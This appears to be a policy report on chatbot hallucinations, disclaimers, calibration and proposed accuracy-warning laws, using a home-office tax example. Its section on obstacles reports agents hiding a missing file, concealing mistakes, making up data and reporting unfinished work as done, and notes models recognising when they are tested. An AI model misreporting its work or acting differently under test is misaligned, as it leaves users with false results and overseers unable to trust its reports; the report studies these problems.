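Companies typically use a fixed notice saying that the chatbot can make mistakes, which experiments find less effective than a hedge on a particular answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one study, showing medical students the standard ChatGPT warning did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements.

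Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors across three kinds of task. A notice that the chatbot often confuses the rules for employees and the self-employed would probably help the employee with the spare room more than a notice that it "can make mistakes."

This complicates the defense that users were warned, but most of the research measured people's behavior rather than their beliefs. Only two of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulated examined skepticism. A company could therefore still argue that users understood the warning and decided to take the risk.

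Companies could show a confidence rating with each answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 5,151 people, conducted partly by researchers at Meta. Participants saw a right or wrong chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, a graphic bubble, information about sources, or no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how people perceived the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Its disappearance matters little to someone who has to act before learning this, for example by filing a tax return.

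People were skeptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. A regulator therefore can't assume that a belief about reliability carries over from one subject to another. This skepticism would help OpenAI rebut an allegation that users treat ChatGPT as a doctor, but the experiment did not cover tax, where people may be more trusting.

A confidence percentage can also mislead. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some of whom took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A company trying to correct one implied claim by displaying "85% confidence" might therefore make another.

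Repetition could weaken any of these notices, because someone who sees the same line under every answer may stop reading it. The hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues lasted about 20 minutes, and they cautioned that people might behave differently with repeated use. A company that wanted to rely on its banner would need to test it on regular users as well as new ones.

The banner may also repeat what many users already know. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025, and unreliability was their most common concern, at 26.7 percent, according to SmarterX's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?* This somewhat supports Mistral's argument that people already know AI systems hallucinate, but it doesn't show that they know how often.

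### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to include more warnings in the answers themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3 percent of the 2022 answers, 12.4 percent in 2023, 7.5 percent in 2024 and 0.97 percent in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 included none.

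The 2022 figure is less reliable than the later one because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model gave a disclaimer in 81 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety. Chatbots never consistently warned people about drug interactions, so the disclaimer rate on that topic could not fall much.

Sharma and colleagues also reported a fall in disclaimers on medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The second number doesn't fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10 percent, which is still a decline from 2023 but a much smaller one.

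The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. This limits the study's value in a case like that of Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT at first recommended a healthcare provider and later stopped. The researchers also sent single questions through a developer interface, so they could not see whether warnings fade during a long conversation or what the consumer app displays around an answer.

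On images, the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. A company could argue that its product no longer needed the warnings it had removed, but it would have to show that accuracy had improved on the kinds of question that lost them. The study had no human participants, so it shows that the message to users changed, but not whether users noticed the change or trusted the answers more.

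### Where the nine-in-ten figure comes from

In its proposed policy, the FTC uses a statistic that users skip fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time. The FTC attributes the finding to an AI developer, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. But Sayyed notes that the cited source is a March 2026 Forbes article with a headline that began "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI."

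The original research, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), used the company's own models to classify 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 by whether each contained any of 11 behaviors, including checking facts. The 8.7 percent behind the headline is a share of conversations, not of users. A user who checked facts in one of ten conversations would be recorded as not checking in the other nine.

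Many conversations also contain little to check, such as a request to make a cover letter friendlier. Anthropic studied only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample excludes anyone who asked one question about a tax deduction and left. Anthropic also warned that users might have checked Claude's claims against their own knowledge without typing anything. Under the FTC's wording, a user whose chat log shows no checking counts as having accepted the answer.

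Later interviews suggest that users do some checking that may not appear in the logs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* reported that 51 percent of 129 people taking the company's AI courses described checking Claude's output against something external, such as documents, tests or another person. These were mostly experienced, motivated users describing their own good habits, so the figure for the public could be far lower. Warren and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American AI users and found that most said they verify answers at least some of the time. Someone who does so could still leave nine in ten answers unchecked, so the surveys and the logs don't necessarily conflict.

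Even a perfect count of how often users check answers would not show whether they believe them. Anthropic's interviewees most often named a lack of expertise in the subject as an obstacle. They may have doubted an answer without being able to judge it, which is a different problem from trusting it too much. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the earlier research it reviews never directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use.

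Some evidence suggests that trust in chatbots makes their errors more harmful. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, and more likely to reach it when the initial answer was right. But the study compared people who already differed in how much they trusted chatbots, so other differences could explain part of the result.

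### Evidence for each of the four claims

Claim (a), that this answer is true, has the best support. People usually adopt the answer they see and become less confident in it when the wording expresses doubt. Their average confidence in the hedging experiment, just under 4 out of 5, suggests that they thought an unhedged answer was probably but not certainly right.

The evidence for claim (b), that the product is usually right, is more indirect. Participants in these experiments mostly rated individual answers, and high ratings for those suggest that participants would also rate the product highly. But participants already had opinions about AI, and a company is not responsible for all of those opinions, just as ECM was not responsible for what people already believed about unlabeled plastic.

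Data from Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that users infer claim (c), that the product would tell users when it could not answer. Participants rated how well they understood what the AI's answers were based on and when those answers might be wrong. Those who had seen only unhedged answers gave an average rating of 4.04 out of 5, although the AI had given them no sign of its errors and they answered incorrectly two-thirds of the questions it got wrong. Among the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system hedged because it could not answer the question properly. One wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

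In the same experiment, however, seeing the system hedge on some answers did not make people trust its unhedged answers more, as would be expected if they read the absence of a hedge as a sign of knowledge. Confidence in unhedged answers averaged 3.88 and 3.95 in the two groups that saw hedges and 3.95 in the group that never saw one. This is also some evidence against the worry that occasional warnings make the answers without them more misleading, though the hedges may have lowered trust in the whole system and hidden such an effect.

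These experiments provide almost no evidence for claim (d), that the company built the product to aim at the best answer, because participants were not asked what companies train their models to do. The FTC chose this claim, which has the least evidence from users to support it.

### The survey a regulator would need

A regulator could test all four claims in one survey, using real screens from the product. Respondents should be people who use, or might use, chatbots for the kind of question at issue. They would see the reply about the spare room as it appears on a phone, with the usual banner beneath it.

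The control group is the hardest part to design. It should see the same tax advice at the same length, but in plain wording that neither expresses doubt nor sounds especially sure. The lengths should match because longer explanations raise confidence on their own. Two more groups could see the confident and plain versions without the banner, to test whether the banner has any effect. A fifth group would see only the product's name and description, to measure what people already believe about chatbots.

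The survey should begin with an open question about what, if anything, respondents conclude about the chatbot from the screen. Specific questions should follow, always with a "don't know" option, because a leading question can create the belief it is supposed to measure.

| Claim | Question | Fact to compare with the replies |
|---|---|---|
| (a) This answer is true | How likely is it that this answer is correct? | The tax code |
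| (b) The product is usually right | Of 100 tax questions like this, how many would it get right? | Its measured error rate on such questions |
| (c) It would say if it did not know | If it had not known the rule, what would it most likely have done? | How often it admits ignorance when it lacks the answer |
| (d) It is built to aim at the best answer | What do you think the company trained it to do? | Training goals and design documents |

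Suppose 60 percent of people who see the confident version think the chatbot would have admitted not knowing, compared with 40 percent of those who see the plain version. The tone would then account for 20 percentage points, the same as the effect of the "biodegradable" label on a plastic bag. With about 390 people in each group, the survey would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. To test materiality, the survey could ask respondents whether knowing the true error rate would change their decision to use or pay for the product.

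If users form the same beliefs from the plain version as from the confident one, the regulator would have to drop the argument about tone. It might still argue that giving any answer implies reliability, using the group that saw no answer as the control.

A single screen is a poor test of claim (b), because that belief probably grows over many conversations. Researchers could instead give new users the product for a few weeks and ask the same questions before and after, while a second group uses a version with neutral wording. This would cost more than a standard copy test, but it would also show whether people stop noticing the banner.

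It is unclear whether anyone has run a large randomized survey on whether people expect a chatbot to admit ignorance. The experiment by Warren and colleagues had random assignment, a large sample and a group without an indicator, but it measured perceived accuracy and trust. AI companies may have asked their own users. The FTC could start cheaply by using its power to demand information from companies to obtain any such research.

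## How often chatbots are wrong, and whether they can say when

An implied claim breaks the law only if it is false or the company lacked good evidence for it. Testers now measure how often models give wrong answers, which bears on claim (b), that the product is usually right. They also measure how often models decline to answer when they lack the answer, which bears on claim (c), that the product would say if it did not know. These tests rarely use the consumer apps and everyday questions that a case would involve.

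### Easy questions

The best current models rarely fail a simple question on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right.

Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the tasks come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated runs and all the variants, the top five averaged 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent.

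These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the exam is weak evidence of how well models handle tax questions.

The gap between the two scores still matters for anyone who uses a chatbot regularly. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors fall at random, someone who asks 20 questions has a 46 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The employee with the spare room might also ask the same question in two different ways and get opposite answers.

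Smaller and faster models did much worse. Of the 12 models charted, the least consistent passed only 18.6 percent of the families when every answer had to be right. Yet all 12 scored at least 98.5 percent when only the best of four attempts counted. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a near-perfect score for a mostly unreliable product. It could also advertise its best model's score to people whose free accounts run on a smaller one.

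### Hard facts, with the option to decline

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that ranks AI models, comes closer to claim (c). It covers factual recall in fields including business, health and law, and a model loses nothing by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis publishes three measures:

- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
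- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. The rest of that group consists of partial answers and refusals.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, since succeeded by Fable 5.2, had the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Those figures imply that it answered about 59 percent correctly and fewer than 5 percent wrongly, and declined or partly answered the other 37 percent.

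Fable 5.1, the more accurate model, also gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. On this test, claim (c) would be mostly false of Fable 5.1 and mostly true of Gemini 4 Carbon.

The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, but this does not mean that 4 percent of its answers were wrong. Since its net score was outside the top three, it can have answered only about half the questions correctly. A product can achieve a very low rate by declining to answer many questions, which may frustrate users who wanted answers.

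Error rates in ordinary use should be lower than these, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for current models and tests recall, whereas a consumer chatbot can often look things up. But the option to decline is a real change from a year earlier. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5 got 44 percent right and 52 percent wrong on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, leaving about 4 percent for all other responses, including "I don't know."

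### Health, law and news

Absolute error rates are harder to find for the subjects where mistakes do the most harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model, it announced 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than the previous version on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that collects such statements. That is a large improvement, but it is consistent with a fall from 20 percent to 9.5 percent or from 2 percent to 0.95 percent, and a user deciding whether to call an accountant needs to know the actual rate.

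HealthBench, an OpenAI test, consists of 5,000 health conversations that testers grade against criteria written by physicians. An answer can fall short of the criteria by leaving out something useful, even if it contains nothing false, so the score is not an error rate.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set new highs on professional benchmarks in law. One demanding legal test, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 tasks in 24 areas of practice. Work that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. That rule is sensible for legal work, but the overall score doesn't separate failures caused by missed requirements from those caused by invented facts. The tasks also come with source documents, which someone typing a one-line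 question about a lease doesn't provide.

Florida cites the public broadcasters' study on news, but that study predates the current models. A regulator would have to repeat it before relying on it against a product sold today.

### Counting errors

Even an honestly measured error rate depends on what the tester counts. OpenAI has measured ChatGPT's factual errors on prompts that resemble real conversations, using another model with web access to find the mistakes. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported the results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, from late 2025: 0.8 percent of individual claims were incorrect, but 5.8 percent of responses contained at least one major error. A company would presumably prefer to advertise the lower figure.

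The reply about the spare room shows why measuring accuracy claim by claim can be misleading. Three of its four claims (the rate, the cap and the filing directions) describe the rule accurately, but the advice is still useless to an employee.

Errors in the test itself are another problem. FutureHouse, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level questions, were probably wrong. A model loses points for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes correcting existing tests and then looking for the hardest one that a model passes with a perfect score. For a tax chatbot, this would mean finding the kinds of question it never gets wrong in testing, which is more useful to the employee than an average over all of tax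 law.

### How a chatbot could report doubt

An error rate describes a product as a whole. To warn a user about a particular answer, the software needs some signal that this answer is less reliable than others, and developers can get one in several ways.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a yes-or-no question, a developer can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and use the result as a measure of the model's confidence. This takes almost no extra work. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, such probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones far better than human readers could.

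The method works poorly for longer text, where a true sentence can have a low probability simply because there are many ways to word it. It is also harder to use with models that reason at length before answering. Once the reasoning has reached "yes," the token "yes" is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was bad.

A developer can instead have the model state its confidence, in words or as a percentage. Users can read this, and it works for answers of any length. But the model generates "90 percent" by the same process as the rest of its text, so the number is informative only if the developer has trained or adjusted it to match actual results. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, most of the early models gave wrong answers with high confidence, and stated confidence typically exceeded accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The exam's questions are unusually hard, which makes overconfidence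 look worse than it would on everyday questions.

Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty without asking the model for a confidence score. The software puts the same question to the model ten times, groups the replies by meaning, and checks how many agree. If six replies allow the deduction and four don't, the software should tell the user. *Humanity's First Exam* gives some reason for optimism, because the top five models reached 100 percent when they had four attempts. Their failures were mostly lapses on tasks they could do, and such lapses tend to show up as disagreement among the replies.

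Generating ten samples requires about ten times as much computing as generating one, however, and the samples can agree and still be wrong. Much of what people write online about home offices is for the self-employed, so a model trained on it could give the employee the same wrong answer all ten times.

Developers can also train a model to abstain by rewarding "I don't know" above a wrong answer. The results from Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that current models can abstain on a large scale, whatever method Google used. But a cautious model will also decline some questions that it would have answered correctly.

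### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. A well-calibrated chatbot that gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence gets about 90 of them right. One that gets only 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

To assess the product as a whole, testers group its answers by stated confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of all answers. The result is the expected calibration error. The calculation below uses 200 answers, including those 100.

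| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap in points | Share of all answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

The expected calibration error is 10 + 1.5 + 1, or 12.5 points. The figure for *Humanity's Last Exam* comes from a variant that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. This variant gives about 14.6 points for this table.

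If these results are stable, the company can fix much of the problem without changing the model, by displaying "70 percent" when the model produces "90 percent." But the correction works only for questions like those in the test. A chatbot that is well calibrated overall could still be badly overconfident about tax if it is underconfident about something else.

Confidence ratings can also be well calibrated but useless. This chatbot got 131 of its 200 answers right. If it had rated its confidence at 65.5 percent for every answer, its expected calibration error would have been zero, but users could not have told from the ratings which answers to check. A regulator who wanted meaningful ratings would therefore also have to ask for a measure of how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that users may misunderstand even a perfect rating.

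### Why models guess

The FTC's proposal attributes hallucinations to technological limitations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces them to two stages of development, and technological limitations explain the first stage's contribution better than the second's.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. A model that wrote only true statements could also do the sorting, so a model that can't tell true from false on some subject will make errors when it writes about it. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are the hardest, since no pattern connects them. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), estimates that a model that has only learned to imitate text will invent such facts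 at a rate roughly equal to the share of them that appear just once in its training data.

Developers then train the model further and grade it on tests. Most of these tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing can only raise a score, as it did in the example of the 100 tax questions.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a right answer earn one point and "I don't know" earn zero, and pick a threshold *t*, the confidence below which the model should stay silent. Set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score from answering is

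*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering scores better on average than not answering when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*). Once both sides are expanded, the −*pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

Applying several penalties to the two models' AA-Omniscience results shows how much the choice of penalty affects their scores. The scores are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

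| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have declined to answer more often if its instructions had specified a heavier penalty. But it shows that neither model is more reliable for every use. Someone brainstorming for a quiz night loses little from a wrong answer and might choose Fable 5.1, while the bottom row is more relevant to someone about to file a tax return. Even the net score published by Artificial Analysis, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, rewards a model for answering when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

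Kalai and colleagues doubt that new hallucination tests will solve the problem while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks are scored. AA-Omniscience is the kind of additional test they thought insufficient, but the top models' results on it suggest that at least some developers now train models to abstain when unsure. A company can therefore no longer argue very convincingly that nobody knows how to build a chatbot that declines to answer.

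### Obstacles that models leave out

Progress has been less steady for AI agents, which carry out tasks with files and software. OpenAI found in two tests that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to report a known obstacle to their work, such as a missing file, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that extra instructions in its coding tool, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception." Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin's *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (2026).

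Suppose an employee asks an agent to fill in a tax return, and the agent cannot open the wage statement but enters a figure anyway and reports that the return is ready. The software's log records the failed attempt to open the file, so the company could use ordinary code to compare the log with the agent's report and warn the employee, without relying on the model's calibration. This differs from a hallucination about tax law, where the model may have no usable signal that it is wrong.

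Such omissions bear directly on claim (c). They are also much harder to excuse as a limit of the technology, particularly after a company has measured them and found an instruction that reduces them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the finding, but it can no longer easily deny knowing about the problem.

Company tests will make a product look better than it is if the model behaves more carefully when it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was in a test. The company had already cautioned, in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." That warning concerned alignment tests, which look for unwanted behavior, and it is unclear how far the problem extends to factual questions. Checking a sample of real conversations,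 with suitable privacy protection, would be the obvious safeguard.

### What companies could disclose now

Whether the law could require any of this is a separate matter, but the engineering supports some kinds of disclosure much better than others.

| Disclosure | Short factual answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tested error rate for a subject | Feasible | Feasible, if the company reports errors per claim and per answer |
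| "I don't know" | Feasible, at the cost of some lost right answers | Partly feasible: the model can decline one point and answer the rest, but less dependably |
| Confidence rating | Feasible on subjects where the company has tested its calibration | One overall number means little; ratings for each claim are possible but costly and less proven |
| Notice that a step failed | Feasible wherever the software keeps a log | Feasible, and most valuable here |
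| A flag on every wrong answer | Not feasible | Not feasible |

An error rate by subject is the easiest figure to produce. A company could assemble 1,000 tax questions that people really ask, have accountants write the answers, test the product as consumers use it, including the free version, and publish the results. If the chatbot got 90 percent right, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. The company would have to repeat the test for each new model, which at the current pace means several times a year. Much of the cost is in writing good questions, which the company could reuse as long as it kept them out of the training data.

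Confidence ratings for short answers are feasible within limits. A developer can combine token probabilities with a few repeated samples, use questions with known answers to correct the result, and display the corrected figure. It would be reasonable to expect developers to do this for questions with one checkable answer, such as a filing deadline. On an unfamiliar kind of question, the rating could be badly off, and the user couldn't tell from the screen.

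Long answers are hard to rate mainly because software has to break the text into claims first, and the claims depend on one another. A checker would find the spare-room reply's rate of five dollars a square foot on a government page and mark it as well supported, and it would do the same with the cap. The reply's error was leaving out that the rule excludes employees. A checker that rates only the claims in the text would miss that omission.

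A simpler remedy might have worked better for that employee. The right answer depended on whether the user was self-employed, which the chatbot had no reason to assume, so it should have been at least as uncertain about the user as about the tax code. It could have asked, or begun its answer with "if you are self-employed." Current models can do either, and a company can test how often its product does so by leaving the deciding fact out of a few hundred questions.

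## Laws that would require warnings or confidence statements

Companies could already publish error rates by subject, but no law in the United States or the EU seems to require them to tell chatbot users how often answers are wrong. In March 2026, the New York legislature passed a bill requiring a simpler notice that answers may be wrong, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November.

### New York's bill

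The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required the "owner, licensee or operator" of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" on its user interface that its outputs "may be inaccurate." The penalty would have been up to $1,000 per violation, counted separately for each user who did not get the notice and for each instance. Companies would have had 90 days to comply.

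The word "licensee" made the bill broad. A shop that licensed a model for its customer-service chat would have had to show the notice, and so would a law firm that licensed one for its own staff. A company that failed to show the notice to a million New Yorkers, once each, could have faced penalties of up to $1 billion. The bill did not specify whether an "instance" was a visit or a single question, or who would enforce it.

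The definition of generative AI may also have been too narrow, and a company looking for a loophole would probably have started there. The definition covered only "self-supervised" models, a term that describes only the first stage of a chatbot's training. *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, a statement from the Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned that the term excludes common hybrid models.

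The bill originated after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations in 2024 against several New York lawmakers, including Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who went on to sponsor the bill, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. The Senate passed a version that year, but the Assembly did not. Gonzalez introduced a new bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 60 to 1 that March, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill*.

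The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025) was stricter than the final text. It required a warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise" users that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate." Lawmakers later removed "consistently" and "inappropriate" and lowered the $25,000 penalty, according to LexBlog. Without "consistently," a company could have argued that one clear notice at the start of a long conversation was enough.

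CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked Hochul in August to veto the bill. It quoted wording that lawmakers had already removed, so its concern that companies might have to read a warning aloud before every spoken answer applied mainly to an older draft. But it was right that a requirement to "display" a notice is a poor fit for voice assistants, and that people learn to ignore warnings they see constantly. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association lobbied Hochul about it.

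Hochul said she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but considered this bill inflexible. It would have applied to artistic and expressive content that nobody intends to be factual, which she thought might violate free-speech protections. The legislature could override the veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, though New York lawmakers rarely do so. Vanel told Campbell he hoped to negotiate a compromise in 2027.

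The bill would have changed little for ChatGPT's users, who already see such a notice. It would have mattered more for Grok, whose warning is in its terms of service and not on the screen where people type. On either product, the notice would not have contradicted claim (b), that the product is usually right.

### Duties in other American laws

Most state laws on chatbots are about whether people know they are dealing with a machine. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required companies to tell consumers they were dealing with AI unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person. The Business Council wanted New York to copy that exemption. But people who know a chatbot is software may not notice when it confuses the tax rules for employees with those for the self-employed.

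Utah requires people in licensed occupations to disclose their use of generative AI in certain high-risk interactions, such as those involving financial, legal or medical advice. California requires clinics and hospitals that send patients clinical information written by AI to disclose that AI wrote it and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message. This exemption suggests that lawmakers were worried about accuracy as well as about who wrote the text. California's rule doesn't apply to a company like OpenAI when it answers the public directly.

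Other laws make developers describe how they build their models. California's AB 2013 requires summaries of training data, and its SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. In June 2026, New York's legislature also passed a bill on disclosing AI use in news stories (Calvert, 2026, *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*). None of the disclosures under these laws would show an employee how often a chatbot gets tax questions wrong.

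### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to disclose AI use but not to warn about errors. Since August 2026, they have had to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. A provider can meet both duties even if its chatbot describes a tax deduction that does not exist.

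The AI Act regulates accuracy for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, which go to the business that deploys the system. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. A general-purpose chatbot that answers a tax question would not normally be high-risk, so a duty to warn about its errors has to come from the UCPD, as it did in Italy's cases.

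The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for online services. Its 2025 consultation covered manipulative interface design, addictive features, unfair personalization, influencer marketing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The accuracy of chatbot answers was not a main topic. In its work program, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it had published the proposal by early December. A broad ban on manipulative design might cover a chatbot that flatters people to keep them subscribed, but it would be difficult to apply to a confident tone.

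European lawmakers probably have more freedom than American ones to require a warning. In 2016 the Court of Justice upheld health warnings covering 65 percent of the front and back of cigarette packs.

### Does mandated disclosure work?

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. For it to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must notice it, read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each mandate also competes for attention with all the others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers like disclosure because it seems to solve a problem while costing the government almost nothing and offending few people. The 60-to-1 vote for a one-sentence notice fits that description.

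For the employee with the spare room, the warning would probably fail at one of the last steps, because "may be inaccurate" does not identify which answers are wrong. General warnings have also had weak results in experiments, which is another reason to doubt that this one would work.

Critics reply that Ben-Shahar and Schneider generalize from badly designed disclosures. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse, payday-loan customers borrowed about 11 percent less after seeing the cost of borrowing in dollars next to the cost of a credit card. They received a specific comparison when they were deciding. A chatbot banner gives users no specific information or comparison, but a tax error rate displayed under a tax answer could give them both.

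Richard Craswell, another law professor, objects that disclosure can work even if most consumers never read it, because it may change what sellers do. When the United States began requiring food labels to list trans fats in 2006, many manufacturers reformulated their products, which also helped shoppers who ignored the labels. Published error rates could work similarly if reviewers compared chatbots and companies competed to improve. A banner that is the same for every product gives companies no such incentive.

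### Four designs

Legislators could write an uncertainty disclosure in at least four ways.

| Design | Cost to the company | Ease of enforcement | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed banner | Almost nothing | Easy: an inspector opens the app | Fairly easy: pale type, or a notice that disappears |
| Warnings only in high-stakes fields | Low, plus software to recognize the subject | Moderate: send sample questions and count the warnings | Moderate: define the fields narrowly, or warn on everything |
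| Published error rates by field | Moderate, and repeated for each new model | Moderate: repeat the test | Easy if the company picks the questions, harder if an outsider keeps them secret |
| Confidence shown per answer | Low for some short answers, high for long ones | Hard: needs many answers whose truth is known | Easy: show a similar safe figure on most answers |

Almost anyone can check the banner, which is its main advantage. New York's pricing law, which makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, shows how to keep sellers from hiding a notice. According to LexBlog, the notice must appear in the same medium as the price, near it and at the same time, in lettering that an average consumer can easily see, whereas the AI bill had no such definition.

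If the law required warnings only for high-stakes questions, poems and holiday pictures wouldn't need them, but somebody would have to decide which questions count. The question about the spare room is plainly financial. Asking whether potato salad is safe after a night on the counter looks like a cooking question, though a wrong answer could make someone ill. A company that feared penalties would warn so often that people would stop reading the warnings, while one that wanted a less cluttered screen would classify fewer questions as medical.

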